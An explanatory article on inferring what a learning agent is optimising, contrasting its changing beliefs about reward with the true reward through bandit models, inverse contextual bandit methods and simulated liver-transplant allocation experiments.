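# What a learning agent is optimising: its changing beliefs about reward and the true reward

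## How does an agent's estimate of reward differ from the true reward?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that learn from reward. An agent here is anything that acts, sees some result and acts again, such as a computer program, a laboratory rat, a transplant surgeon or a person picking a film. Its policy is the rule that maps what it knows to its next action, or to a probability for each possible action. Reward is a number that measures how well an action turned out, and a reward function assigns such a number to every action in every situation. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the agent's goal as choosing the policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards.

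An agent can pursue reward without knowing what brings it. Someone new to a film service does not yet know which genres they enjoy most, and a hospital that starts to offer a new operation does not yet know which patients gain most from it. Such an agent acts on its current estimate of what brings reward, and the estimate may be wrong. An observer who asks what the agent is optimising can therefore name either the reward function that produces its rewards or the estimate that guided it when it acted. The two are nearly the same for an agent that has learned its task well, but while the agent is still learning they can differ a great deal and may even rank the options in opposite orders.

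Researchers call the agent's estimate a belief, meaning whatever the agent stores about the likely size of rewards. The term does not imply conscious thought, and in a program a belief may be a short list of numbers.

### Choosing between options of unknown value

The simplest problem of this kind is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. The agent faces several options, each with its own average reward. In every round it picks one and receives a reward that varies randomly around that option's average, but it doesn't learn what reward the others would have given. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) uses the example of two friends at a casino. One friend, the learner, switches between machines in response to wins and losses. The other, the observer, sees which machines the learner plays but not what they pay out, and tries to work out how good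 the learner believes each machine to be.

In a contextual bandit, the agent also sees a set of features for every option before each choice, so what it learns from one choice carries over to new options with similar features. Its choices don't affect which situations come up later. Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2022) model liver transplantation this way in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*. When a donor organ arrives, the options are the patients on the waiting list, the features are the characteristics of the organ and of each patient, and the choice is who receives the organ. That choice has almost no effect on which organs arrive next month, so an agent that knew the rewards could take the best option every time without planning ahead.

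In their model the average reward of an option is a weighted sum of its features:

average reward = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Here x₁ to xₖ are the features and w₁ to wₖ are fixed weights. The list of weights is the reward parameter, and an agent that learns the weights has learned the rewards.

An agent that always takes the option it currently rates highest can stay wrong about the options forever. For example, a diner who had one bad meal at the better of two restaurants and now goes only to the other never gets the evidence that would correct the mistake. Exploration means choosing an option partly to learn from the result, while giving up some immediate reward. Exploitation means using what the agent already knows, and a good bandit method has to balance the two.

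Regret measures the price of not having known the rewards from the start. After T rounds,

regret = T × (average reward of the best option) − (total of the average rewards of the options chosen)

A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round tends to zero. Regret depends only on the true rewards, not on how the agent rates its performance, so a learner can accumulate regret while doing very well by its own estimate.

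Two rules for turning beliefs into choices come up again and again. Under softmax choice, also called Boltzmann choice, the agent picks each option with a probability proportional to e raised to the power (c × estimated reward). The number c is a consistency parameter. At c = 0 the agent picks at random, and as c grows it takes the option it rates highest more and more reliably. With only two options, A and B, the rule reduces to

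probability of A = 1 / (1 + e^(−c × d))

where d is the estimated reward of A minus that of B. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, who call c the rationality parameter, point out that softmax choice is not in itself a model of learning or of exploration. It describes an agent that acts imperfectly on whatever estimate it has, and a modeller has to add some account of how the estimate changes.

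In Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, an agent explores because it is uncertain about the rewards. It holds a probability distribution over the possible rewards, draws one set of rewards at random from it, and takes the option that is best in that draw. The probability that it picks an option therefore equals the probability it assigns to that option being the best. Suppose the agent's belief about A's reward minus B's is a normal distribution with mean −1. It will pick A about 16 percent of the time if the standard deviation is 1, but only about 2 percent of the time if it is 0.5. Its best guess is the same in both cases but its behaviour differs, so a description of an agent's beliefs has to include its uncertainty as well as its best guess.

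A learner's estimate of reward can differ from the true reward for a long time even if the learner reasons without error. In the usual case where beliefs and reward noise are both normally distributed, a learner that updates by Bayes' rule takes a weighted average of its initial estimate and the rewards it has received since. Suppose A is truly better than B by 1, but the learner starts out believing that A is worse by 1, with as much confidence as ten direct comparisons would give it. After ten comparisons, its estimate of the difference will be 0 on average. After ninety, it will average 0.8, which is still below the true value of 1.

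Real learners may do worse, because they can stop exploring too early, as the diner did, or forget what they have learned. One agent simulated by Hüyük and colleagues gradually learns the true weights and then partly forgets them.

### From behaviour back to reward

Whereas the problems above go from rewards to behaviour, inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain an agent's observed behaviour. Russell (1998) introduced the problem to artificial intelligence researchers in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. One classic version searches for the reward function under which the observed behaviour comes closest to optimal.

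Methods of this kind usually assume that the agent already behaves almost optimally. That may be a fair approximation for a chess master or an experienced driver, but it is a bad one for a beginner, because the method can only explain a beginner's mistakes as part of the reward function. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends films to someone who is still finding out what they like, and who tries a range of genres before settling on thrillers. A system that treats every choice as near-optimal will infer that the person has broad and rather weak tastes, when they actually have a strong preference for thrillers that they had not yet discovered.

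Hüyük and colleagues try to infer both the true reward parameter and the agent's belief trajectory, whereas inverse reinforcement learning looks for a single quantity. The true reward parameter is the list of weights that generates the agent's rewards. The belief at time t is the agent's probability distribution over possible weights at the start of step t. In the simplest version, it is a normal distribution, with a mean for each weight and a set of variances and covariances. The belief trajectory is the sequence of these beliefs from the first step to the last. The observer tries to infer both quantities from a record of the contexts and the agent's choices. The record doesn't include the rewards because they are internal to the agent.

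In their model of a single step, the agent draws one candidate list of weights from its current belief and chooses an option by the softmax rule, as though the candidate were correct. The true weights generate a reward for that option, and the agent uses that reward to revise its belief before the next step.

The true weights enter this cycle only when the reward arrives, after the agent has chosen, so they can affect later choices only by changing what the agent believes. If an observer already knows the agent's belief and the options in front of it, also knowing the true reward does not help predict the present choice. For example, a surgeon who has not yet learned that a particular blood measurement matters will ignore it, however much it matters.

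Hüyük and colleagues describe the true reward as an objective quantity that captures what the agent "ought to be" optimising, and the belief trajectory as a subjective one that captures what the agent "appears to be" optimising. They note that earlier researchers studying agents whose behaviour changes over time had tried to infer only the true reward. That is enough for apprenticeship learning, which trains a machine to do a task at least as well as the person it watched, but not for understanding what the person was doing.

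They illustrate that second purpose with a clinical guideline. Clinicians used to base a certain decision on feature C, and policy-makers issue a guideline telling them to rely on features A and B. Some years later, the policy-makers want to know whether practice has changed accordingly. A single reward function fitted to the whole period would blend the old habits with the new ones. A belief trajectory could show that the weight on A rose after the guideline came out while the weight on B stayed the same. That would mean the guideline had only partly worked, and someone should find out why.

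Petriconi and colleagues also try to infer the learner's beliefs, because these govern how an agent behaves while it is still learning. They add that, unless the observer has another source of information, actions can reveal only what the agent believes about reward. This follows directly from the cycle described above for any single moment, but it is more debatable over a long run, because a learner revises its beliefs in response to rewards, and those revisions may therefore contain information about the rewards.

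The words "objective" and "subjective" can mislead, because the true reward may be a fact about the agent rather than the outside world. In the film example, it is how much the viewer will enjoy a thriller when they see one. People usually call taste subjective, but it counts as objective here because it does not depend on what the viewer currently thinks, and viewers can be wrong about what they like.

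The phrase "appears to be" also limits the claim. Hüyük and colleagues do not claim to identify an agent's real intentions, because humans are complex and only partly rational. The inferred trajectory describes how the agent effectively behaves, in terms of the weights that would produce that behaviour. A transplant community of hundreds of clinicians may have no single belief, but it is still useful to ask what weights would produce its decisions.

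Researchers also infer agents' beliefs about the current state of the world from behaviour, and these are easy to confuse with beliefs about reward. A doctor may be unsure whether a patient has liver fibrosis, which is uncertainty about the state. The same doctor may also be unsure how much a transplant helps patients who have fibrosis, which is uncertainty about reward. Treating the reward weights as a hidden part of the state that never changes puts both in the same mathematical form, but they still differ for an observer. An observer who knows how the doctor reasons can reconstruct the doctor's belief about the patient's condition from the test results and treatments on file, but can't do the same for a belief about reward, because it comes from rewards that only the learner saw.

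### Three things that "what it is optimising" can mean

People use this phrase in at least three ways, and some disagreements about it are only about which meaning the speaker intends. The film viewer is a convenient example.

The viewer wants to enjoy the films. This is the aim in Murphy's definition, to get as much reward as possible, whatever turns out to give it. It stays the same from the first evening to the hundredth. Nearly every other viewer shares it, so it is almost useless for predicting which film anyone will choose, but it does explain why the viewer pays attention to how each film went and adjusts.

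The viewer enjoys thrillers most. This preference is the true reward function, and it too stays the same from the first evening to the hundredth, although nobody knows it on the first evening.

In the second week, the viewer thinks comedies are probably the best choice. This is the viewer's current estimate, which was different last week and may change again next week. Choosing a comedy follows from that estimate and serves the viewer's standing aim as well as the viewer knows how, but it scores poorly on the true reward.

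An agent that explores does not always choose the option it currently expects to be best. The viewer might put on a western to find out how much they like it, even though they expect to like it a little less than a comedy. This choice is consistent with the viewer's belief as a whole, because the viewer is quite uncertain about westerns. An observer would be wrong to take it as a sign that the viewer likes westerns, or as a mistake. Under Thompson sampling, such choices occur regularly and at a predictable rate, so to explain them an observer has to recover the spread of the viewer's belief as well as its centre.

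All this assumes that the viewer's taste doesn't change. If it does, the true reward changes too. That is different from a change in the agent's belief about the reward, even when the two look the same to an observer.

### What kind of "ought" this is

The statement that an agent ought to be optimising the true reward is about success at a task, not morality. The vocabulary comes from decision analysis, by way of an earlier paper by the same three researchers. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of inquiry. Normative analysis is the study of what ideal behaviour would be, prescriptive analysis is the study of how to bring actual behaviour closer to the ideal, and descriptive analysis is the study of how existing behaviour compares with the ideal. "Ideal" means ideal for a given utility function, usually in the sense of maximising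 its expected value. The inquiry does not cover whether that utility function is a good one to have.

A pickpocket who is still learning which passengers carry cash has a true reward function, like any other learner. If the people on the airport train carry the most, then the pickpocket ought to work the airport train. Here "ought" means only that this choice would bring this agent the most reward, not that theft is recommended.

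The distinction has some practical importance in medicine. For their simulated experiments, Hüyük and colleagues set the true reward weights using a linear regression on how long patients survived after a transplant. A simulated agent should therefore favour patients whose features are associated with long survival. Whether a health service should allocate livers that way, or by urgency or time on the waiting list, is an ethical and political question that an observer could not answer even by recovering the simulated weights exactly.

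### A worked example

The true reward and an agent's changing beliefs about it can give very different accounts of the same behaviour. In a simple example, an agent repeatedly chooses between A and B, and A's true reward is higher by 1. As the agent learns, its estimate of this difference is −1 in the first period, 0 in the second and +1 in the third, with the same number of choices in each. (A real learner's estimate would change gradually, but steps keep the sums simple.) The agent chooses by the softmax rule with consistency 2, so the probability that it picks A is 1/(1 + e²) = 0.12 in the first period, 0.50 in the second and 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88 in the third.

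An observer might explain the agent's choices using its actual beliefs in each period, the single fixed reward difference that best fits the whole record, or the true reward difference of 1. All three explanations use the same softmax rule with the same consistency, so each gives a probability for every choice the agent made.

The usual score for such predictions is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the explanation gave to the agent's actual choice. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score the most. An explanation that gave every actual choice a probability of 1 would score 0, while one that treated every choice as a fair coin toss would score 0.69.

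| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed advantage of A | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Probability that the agent picks A | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Log loss using the belief trajectory | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Log loss using the best single fixed reward | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Log loss using the true reward | 1.89 | 1.13 | 0.37 | 1.13 |
| True reward lost per choice | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

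Most of the error in predicting the agent's choices from the true reward comes from the first period. The prediction is that the agent will pick A with probability 0.88, as it would if it knew A was better by 1, but the actual agent picks B 88 percent of the time. Each choice of B had a predicted probability of only 0.12 and adds 2.13 to the log loss, while each choice of A adds 0.13. The expected loss per choice is 0.88 × 2.13 + 0.12 × 0.13, or about 1.89. By the third period the agent's belief matches the true reward, so the two explanations become identical.

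Over the whole record, the true reward scores 1.13, much worse than a coin toss. The belief trajectory scores 0.47. Its score is above zero because the agent's choices are partly random, so no explanation could predict them exactly.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would fit a single fixed reward to all three periods. Over the three periods together, the agent picks A half the time, so the best-fitting difference in reward between A and B is 0, which would mean that the agent is indifferent between them. This is correct for the middle period but wrong for the other two, in opposite directions. Using the true reward and fitting the consistency parameter instead doesn't solve the problem. The best-fitting consistency is also 0, which would mean that the agent knows the true reward but chooses at random. Neither result shows that the agent was learning.

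The comparison favours the belief trajectory by assuming that the observer already knows the agent's beliefs. In practice the observer must estimate them, and an explanation with three free parameters will always fit past choices at least as well as an explanation with one. A fair test on real data would score each explanation on choices the observer had not used to fit it.

The order changes when the purpose is to decide what to do next. The last row of the table gives the average reward the agent loses per choice by not always picking A. With 100 choices in each period, its regret is 88, then 50, then 12, for a total of 150. A program that imitated the agent's whole record would lose 0.50 per choice, as would one that accepted the fixed reward of 0 and treated the options as equal. A program that had the true reward would pick A every time and lose nothing. The agent's final belief would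 work just as well in this example, because the agent happened to finish learning before the record ended. If the record had stopped after the second period, the latest belief would have been that A and B are equally good, and nothing in the trajectory itself would have shown that the agent had more to learn.

So the true reward can be the best guide to behaving well even when it is the worst account of how an agent has behaved. An observer should choose which quantity to recover based on its intended use. The policy-makers with their guideline need to know how the agent's beliefs about reward changed over time, while an engineer who wants to build a system that allocates organs better than past clinicians needs the true reward.

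In 1998, Russell asked whether an observer could determine a reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning". *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) quotes this question and argues that much of the information about reward comes from the learning period. An expert who always picks A shows only that A is better, not by how much. A learner that tries B for a while and then drops it reveals more, because when it stops is a clue to how bad B is. To use that clue, though, the observer has to reason about the learner's beliefs, which it can't see and which depend on rewards that nobody recorded.

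## How can beliefs be inferred when the rewards were never recorded?

In what Hüyük and colleagues call the inverse contextual bandit problem, an observer tries to recover both the true reward and the learner's belief trajectory from contexts and choices alone. The observer has a record of the context xₜ and the action aₜ for each step t from 1 to T. The unknowns are the true reward parameter ρ and the beliefs β₁, β₂, …, β_T. The observer chooses the mathematical form of these unknowns in advance, but the problem does not require the learner to learn well.

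There are far more unknowns than recorded choices. In one set of simulations, Hüyük and colleagues used 500 donor organs, two candidate patients for each and eight features, so the observer has 500 two-way choices to work from. The unknowns include 500 rewards and, if the learner draws a new list of weights from its belief at every step, 500 lists of eight weights. The observer can infer them only by making fairly strong assumptions about how these quantities depend on one another.

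### What a complete record would allow

The problem is much easier when the observer sees everything that changed the agent's mind. Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, studied experts who cannot see the true state of the world and act on a belief about it. After taking action a and observing z, such an expert updates by the rule

new belief in state s′ ∝ P(z | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) × (old belief in s)

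where ∝ means "proportional to" and the sum runs over all the states the world might have been in before. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a patient has liver fibrosis, and orders a test that comes back positive for 80 percent of patients with fibrosis and 10 percent of those without. A positive result raises the doctor's belief to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or about 77 percent. Anyone with the patient's file, the test's error rates and the doctor's starting belief can do the same sum. Choi and Kim's observer therefore has only the reward function left to find.

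*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) covers less complete records. Its observer sees the state of the world and the agent's actions, but may see all, some or none of what the agent sensed. From this, the observer estimates the agent's beliefs over time and the parameters of its internal model. This is closer to the bandit problem because some of the evidence behind the beliefs can be missing. However, the beliefs are still about the state of the world, and the method assumes the agent solves its task rationally given its own model of it.

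Standard statistical methods for tracking a hidden quantity through time require data on its inputs and outputs at each step, so they don't apply directly to the inverse contextual bandit problem. Here the hidden quantity is the learner's belief. Its inputs are the context, the action and the reward, but every reward is missing. Its output is the list of weights that the learner draws, which is also unobserved. Hüyük and colleagues can still make progress because they assume they know how the drawn weights determine the likelihood of each choice, and how the true weights determine what reward each choice would probably have brought.

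### A learner that follows Bayes' rule

Their first method, Bayesian ICB (short for inverse contextual bandits), assumes a specific kind of learner. The reward for choosing an option with features x is normally distributed around the weighted sum ρ·x, with a noise variance σ² that is the same for every option. The learner's belief at step t is also normal, with mean μₜ and covariance matrix Σₜ. After drawing a list of weights ρₜ from it and making a softmax choice, as described earlier, the learner receives a reward r and updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

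Σₜ₊₁ = (Σₜ⁻¹ + x xᵀ / σ²)⁻¹

μₜ₊₁ = Σₜ₊₁ (Σₜ⁻¹ μₜ + r x / σ²)

Here x stands for the features of the chosen option. With a single feature, the matrices become ordinary numbers. Suppose the learner starts with mean 0 and variance 1, the noise variance is 1, the chosen option has feature value 1 and the reward is 2. Then

new variance = 1 / (1/1 + 1²/1) = 0.5

new mean = 0.5 × (0/1 + 2 × 1/1) = 1

The learner expected a reward of 0 and got 2. Its starting belief had the same variance as the noise in a single reward, so its new estimate was 1, halfway between the two.

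If the reward had been −2, the new mean would have been −1, but the variance would still have been 0.5. The formula for the variance doesn't include the reward, so an observer who knows the starting belief and the noise can work out how certain the learner is at every step from its choices alone. Petriconi and colleagues use the same fact in their method, which inverts choice probabilities directly. The observer still has to infer the mean, which in this example is half the reward.

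The learner's later choices are evidence about that missing reward. Suppose the learner next chooses between an option with feature value 1 and another with feature value 0, and always takes the one that looks better under the weight it draws. It will take the first option whenever the drawn weight is positive, which happens 92 percent of the time if the earlier reward was 2 and 8 percent if it was −2. So the learner is nearly twelve times as likely to take the first option if the reward was 2 as if it was −2.

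The inference also depends on the observer's view of the true weight. If the true weight is 1, a reward of 2 was about 55 times as likely as a reward of −2 before the observer considered the second choice. The agent's choice of the first option raises that ratio to about 640, whereas choosing the other would have lowered it to a little under 5. Bayesian ICB combines these two kinds of evidence over the whole record.

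### Filling in the missing rewards

Once the observer has fixed the learner's starting belief, the update formulas turn any list of rewards into exactly one belief trajectory. Inferring the trajectory therefore comes down to filling in the missing rewards. Hüyük and colleagues do this in a loop:

1. Guess the true weights and the learner's starting belief.
2. Draw a plausible list of rewards, given these guesses and the current version of the weights that the learner drew at each step.
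3. Draw a plausible list of weights for each step, given those rewards and the choice the learner actually made.
4. Alternate between steps 2 and 3 many times, keeping the results.
5. Adjust the guesses from step 1 so that the filled-in histories become more probable, then go back to step 2.

Alternating between two sets of unknowns in this way is a form of Gibbs sampling. The larger loop, which fills in missing data and then improves the guesses, resembles the expectation-maximisation algorithm.

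The single-feature example illustrates step 2. Suppose the current guesses are 1 for the true weight and 2 for the weight the learner drew before its second choice. The first reward would be about 1 judging by the true weight alone, and about 4 judging by the drawn weight alone, because only a reward of 4 would have centred the learner's belief on 2. The formula weights these two estimates by their precision, which gives the missing reward a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 2/3, and the method draws a value from it. When the learner makes more choices, each reward also has to fit the weights drawn before every later choice, because it affected all the later beliefs.

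Step 3 uses the learner's actual choices. For each step in the record, the algorithm takes two candidate lists of weights from the learner's current belief and compares how probable each makes the learner's choice. It keeps the first candidate if that candidate makes the choice at least as probable as the second does. Otherwise, it keeps the first with a probability equal to the first candidate's figure divided by the second's. If the first gives the choice a probability of 0.3 and the second gives it 0.6, the algorithm keeps the first candidate half the time. This is one round of Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard technique, and it favours weights that the learner might plausibly have held and that fit what it did.

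The learner's choices stop the loop from merely returning the observer's starting guess, even though the observer uses a guess about the true weights to fill in the rewards and then uses those rewards to improve the guess. In the example, a guess of 1 produced rewards averaging 2. A true weight of 2 would explain those rewards better, so the guess should rise. If the drawn weight stayed fixed at 2 and the observer moved all the way to the best guess in each round, the guesses would go 1, 2, 2.67, 3.11 and so on, approaching 4. In practice, the algorithm takes a small step in each round, redraws the learner's weights and takes account of the observer's prior opinion about ρ.

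The end point of 4 is twice the weight that the learner acted on. The observer infers that a learner that moves only halfway from its starting belief to its first reward, and still arrives at 2, must have received a reward of about 4. This is how the method can estimate the true reward before the learner has finished discovering it. But the doubling comes entirely from the assumed updating rule and starting belief. If the learner instead adopted its latest reward as its belief, the right answer would be 2.

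Bayesian ICB returns a single estimate of the true weights and many possible belief trajectories (1,000 in the published experiments). The spread of each belief shows how unsure the learner was about the rewards, while the differences between the sampled trajectories show how unsure the observer is about what the learner believed.

The observer also has to supply the reward noise and the consistency of the softmax rule. Hüyük and colleagues set the noise's standard deviation to 0.10 and the consistency to 20. Their simulated learners had the same consistency, but an observer of real clinicians wouldn't know the true value. The observer can relax the assumption of Bayes' rule more easily. Hüyük and colleagues point out that the same approach could fit learners with other updating rules, including a flexible function estimated from the data, as long as the observer can write the rule as a formula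 with adjustable parameters.

### Beliefs that drift

Their second method, nonparametric ICB, does without an updating rule. It assumes only that beliefs usually change a little at a time. The centre of the learner's belief at step t is βₜ, and

βₜ = βₜ₋₁ + a random change

where each change comes from the same normal distribution with mean 0, independently of the others. Mathematicians call this kind of random drift a Wiener process. The observer chooses the typical size of a change. In Hüyük and colleagues' experiments the variance was 0.00005 for each weight, so before seeing any choices the observer expects a weight to move by about 0.007 in one step and by about 0.16 over 500 steps.

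The fitting procedure is simpler because it has no rewards to fill in. It alternates between drawing the weights used at each step, exactly as before, and drawing a whole belief trajectory that fits those weights. A record of two steps shows how the second part works. Suppose there is one feature, and both the typical drift and the spread of the learner's belief have variance 1. If the learner's drawn weights were ρ₁ and ρ₂, then the best estimates of the centres of its beliefs are

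β₁ = 0.4ρ₁ + 0.2ρ₂

β₂ = 0.2ρ₁ + 0.6ρ₂

For drawn weights of 1 and 2, the estimates are 0.8 and 1.4. Each estimate depends on both steps, so a later choice helps determine an earlier belief. Both estimates are closer to zero than the drawn weights because the drift starts from zero.

The drift assumption makes a large jump in belief improbable, but the observer will still infer one if a long enough run of choices can't be explained without it. The observer's drift setting controls how long that run has to be. The estimated belief hardly moves if the setting is close to zero, while a very large setting makes each estimate depend almost entirely on a single choice.

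Leaving out an updating rule makes the method flexible, but it also means the method gives no estimate of the true reward. Without the rule, the rewards drop out of the model, and they were the only link between the true weights and the trajectory. If the estimated weight on a blood measurement rises for ten years and then levels off, the clinicians may have learned its correct value, or they may have stopped learning too soon.

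The method also holds the spread of the learner's belief constant, which can distort the results. In the earlier Thompson sampling example, halving the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 made the learner pick A much less often, although its best guess stayed at −1. A method that keeps the standard deviation at 1 can only fit this change by moving the best guess from −1 to −2. The learner would then appear to have lowered its estimate of A, when it had only become more certain.

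| | Bayesian ICB | Nonparametric ICB |
|---|---|---|
| How beliefs change | By Bayes' rule, in response to rewards | By random drift, with small changes more likely than large ones |
| Form of the true reward | Weighted sum of features plus normal noise | Any form that the observer can put into the choice rule |
| Learner's uncertainty | Changes with experience | Constant, set by the observer |
| Estimate of the belief trajectory | Yes | Yes |
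| Estimate of the true reward | Yes | No |

The choice between Bayesian and nonparametric ICB depends on what the observer wants to know and is willing to assume. Hüyük and colleagues suggest that policy-makers could use an estimate of the true reward to write a new guideline, which might lead to better decisions than any in the record. They would need Bayesian ICB for this, and would have to accept its account of how clinicians learn. A trajectory of beliefs is enough to check whether an existing guideline changed practice. Nonparametric ICB is safer for that purpose, because clinicians who switch to a new rule on the day it takes effect are not updating on rewards. In simulations, each method was generally more accurate for the kind of learner it suits.

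### A separate reward for each period

A more obvious way to follow a change in behaviour is to divide the record into periods, fit a fixed reward function to each by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, and read the results in order. Hüyük and colleagues test a version with periods of equal length and another that uses change-point inference, in which an algorithm cuts the record where behaviour seems to shift. In both versions, the estimated reward function stays constant within each period and changes only at the boundaries. A change-point method is a natural choice if practice changed abruptly a few times, but there are no such boundaries when a learner's beliefs change a little after every reward.

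The more serious weakness is that each period's estimate uses only that period's choices. In the earlier worked example, the learner at one stage thinks A and B are equally good and chooses with consistency 2. An observer with 50 choices from that stage can estimate the believed difference with a standard error of about 0.14. With five choices, the standard error is about 0.45. With one choice, an infinite difference fits the data best, and only the observer's prior opinion keeps the estimate finite. Shorter periods therefore follow changes in belief more closely but make every estimate noisier.

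Both versions of ICB avoid this trade-off by linking neighbouring beliefs, one through the updating rule and the other through the drift assumption. The learner's belief in March is good evidence about its belief in April, and fitting the two months separately discards that evidence. In Hüyük and colleagues' main simulations, this loss was large enough that dividing the record into periods gave worse estimates of belief than fitting a single fixed reward to all of it. Dividing the record did help in a further test where behaviour changed abruptly twice.

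### When the outcomes are on record

Whether rewards are treated as hidden depends on the modelling choice as well as the data. Hospitals record what happened to their patients, and *Inverse Online Learning* (Chan, Curth and van der Schaar, 2022) uses those outcomes to study how clinicians decide whether to accept a donor liver for a patient. The observer sees the context, a yes-or-no decision and the outcome, in this case how long the patient survived. The method infers the perceived treatment effect, which is how much better the decision-maker thought the outcome would be with the intervention than without it, rather than a reward function.

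The model represents the decision-maker's experience as a memory, a list of numbers that nobody observes. After each case, a neural network updates the memory using that case's context, decision and outcome. A second network turns the memory into a weight for each feature. The weighted sum of the next patient's features is the perceived effect of accepting the organ, and the higher it is, the more likely the decision-maker is to accept. Because the memory doesn't include the next patient's features, the weights can't be tailored to that patient and have to represent the decision-maker's general views about which features matter.

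Chan and colleagues describe the method as a generalised nonparametric extension of inverse contextual bandits (ICB), apart from its focus on treatment effects. Unlike Bayesian ICB, it estimates the updating rule from the data, so it can represent a decision-maker who gives too much weight to recent or very bad outcomes, or whose beliefs never converge on the truth. Unlike nonparametric ICB, it can show what the decision-maker reacted to. In the transplant data, when a centre turned down an organ and the patient then did badly, the centre became less likely to turn down the next one, and this shift was larger than the shift after a good outcome. But the method needs a lot of data and can overfit when there is too little.

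Chan and colleagues also assume that the decision-maker always favours the action that seems best for the present case, and argue that a clinician who did otherwise would be acting with malicious intent. The assumption is reasonable for most treatment decisions, but it makes the method unsuitable for learners that explore, because an exploratory choice would count as evidence that the learner expected it to go well.

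Hüyük and colleagues considered using survival as feedback in their transplant analysis but decided against it. They would have had to assume how much a death or a survival changes a clinician's beliefs, whereas real allocation rules rely on scores calculated from features known at the time of the decision. Chan and colleagues estimate the size of that change, but they still have to assume that clinicians were trying to improve survival. If clinicians also care about fairness or urgency, the model will represent those concerns as beliefs about survival.

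When outcomes are recorded, an observer can estimate the true treatment effect separately, using well-established statistical methods, and compare it with the perceived effect. Chan and colleagues made a version of this comparison when they tested how well several methods predicted decisions held back from fitting. Each method's score was the probability that it ranked a randomly chosen accepted offer above a randomly chosen rejected one, so guessing would score 0.5. A method that estimated the true effects and assumed that clinicians acted on them scored 0.553. A linear model of the clinicians' choices with fixed weights scored 0.798, and the model with a memory scored 0.824. Most of the improvement therefore came from dropping the assumption that clinicians knew the true effects, and a much smaller part came from tracking how their views changed.

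## How accurate were the inferred beliefs, and what did they show about liver allocation?

No record exists of what a clinician believed on a given day, so nobody can check an inferred belief against the real one. Hüyük and colleagues therefore measured accuracy on simulated agents whose beliefs they knew. They took the patients and organs from real US transplant records and had a program make the choices, a design they call semi-synthetic. Each agent made 500 two-way choices using eight features. Three are blood tests: creatinine, which rises when the kidneys fail; bilirubin, a pigment that builds up when the liver fails; and INR, which measures how slowly the blood clots. The others are age, blood-type mismatch, weight difference, dialysis and life support.

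Of the seven agents, the stationary agent knows the true weights from the start and never changes. Three agents learn by Bayes' rule and differ only in how they choose. The sampling agent uses Thompson sampling, the optimistic agent favours options it is unsure about, and the greedy agent acts on its best guess. The other three follow a script instead of learning from rewards, and begin with equal weights on the eight features. The stepping agent switches to the true weights halfway through the record. The linear agent moves towards them at a steady rate and reaches them at the end. The regressing agent reaches them at the halfway point and then forgets at the same rate. The design allows for partial forgetting, but in the published runs this agent returned all the way to equal weights.

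Hüyük and colleagues scored each method by comparing its estimate of the centre of the agent's belief with the true centre. They summed the absolute errors in the eight weights and averaged the totals over the whole record. The table gives averages over five runs. The uniform guess ignores the agent's choices and puts a weight of −1/8 on every feature. Fixed-reward inference is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, fitted to the whole record at once.

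| Agent | Uniform guess | Fixed-reward inference | Five periods, change-point method | Bayesian ICB | Nonparametric ICB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 0.477 | 0.252 | 0.272 | 0.120 | 0.201 |
| Sampling | 0.395 | 0.206 | 0.334 | 0.140 | 0.178 |
| Optimistic | 0.391 | 0.241 | 0.280 | 0.121 | 0.152 |
| Greedy | 0.385 | 0.248 | 0.277 | 0.120 | 0.149 |
| Stepping | 0.238 | 0.262 | 0.294 | 0.234 | 0.150 |
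| Linear | 0.238 | 0.165 | 0.282 | 0.153 | 0.134 |
| Regressing | 0.238 | 0.154 | 0.278 | 0.147 | 0.140 |

Only the sampling agent behaves exactly as Bayesian ICB assumes. The method's average error for that agent was 0.140, or about 0.018 per weight, compared with 0.206 for fixed-reward inference. Bayesian ICB did at least as well on the optimistic and greedy agents, which update their beliefs in the same way but choose actions differently.

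These gaps are less certain than they look. The 0.206 has a standard error of 0.09, which is larger than the gap itself. On the stationary agent, fixed-reward inference had twice the average error of Bayesian ICB, with a standard error of 0.24, even though its assumption is exactly right for that agent. At least one of the five runs must have gone very badly, which suggests a problem with the fitting rather than the assumption.

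A further test supports this. Hüyük and colleagues gave the agents rewards that depended on the squares of three features, which none of the methods allowed for. On the stationary agent, fixed-reward inference had an error of only 0.125 and did better than both versions of ICB. One of the two ICB versions still did best on each of the other six agents.

The result for the stepping agent is firmer. Nonparametric ICB had an error of 0.150 (standard error 0.01), compared with 0.262 (standard error 0.02) for fixed-reward inference. Fixed-reward inference did worse than the uniform guess, and Bayesian ICB did hardly any better. This is partly because the three scripted agents start from exactly uniform weights, which gives the guess an unfair advantage. For the first half of the stepping agent's record, the guess is perfect. On the regressing agent, fixed-reward inference came within 0.014 of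 the best method, which is about the size of the statistical error.

Dividing the record more finely made the inferred beliefs less accurate. For the sampling agent, the error was 0.369 with five equal periods, 0.407 with ten, and 1.134 when each of the 500 choices had its own estimate.

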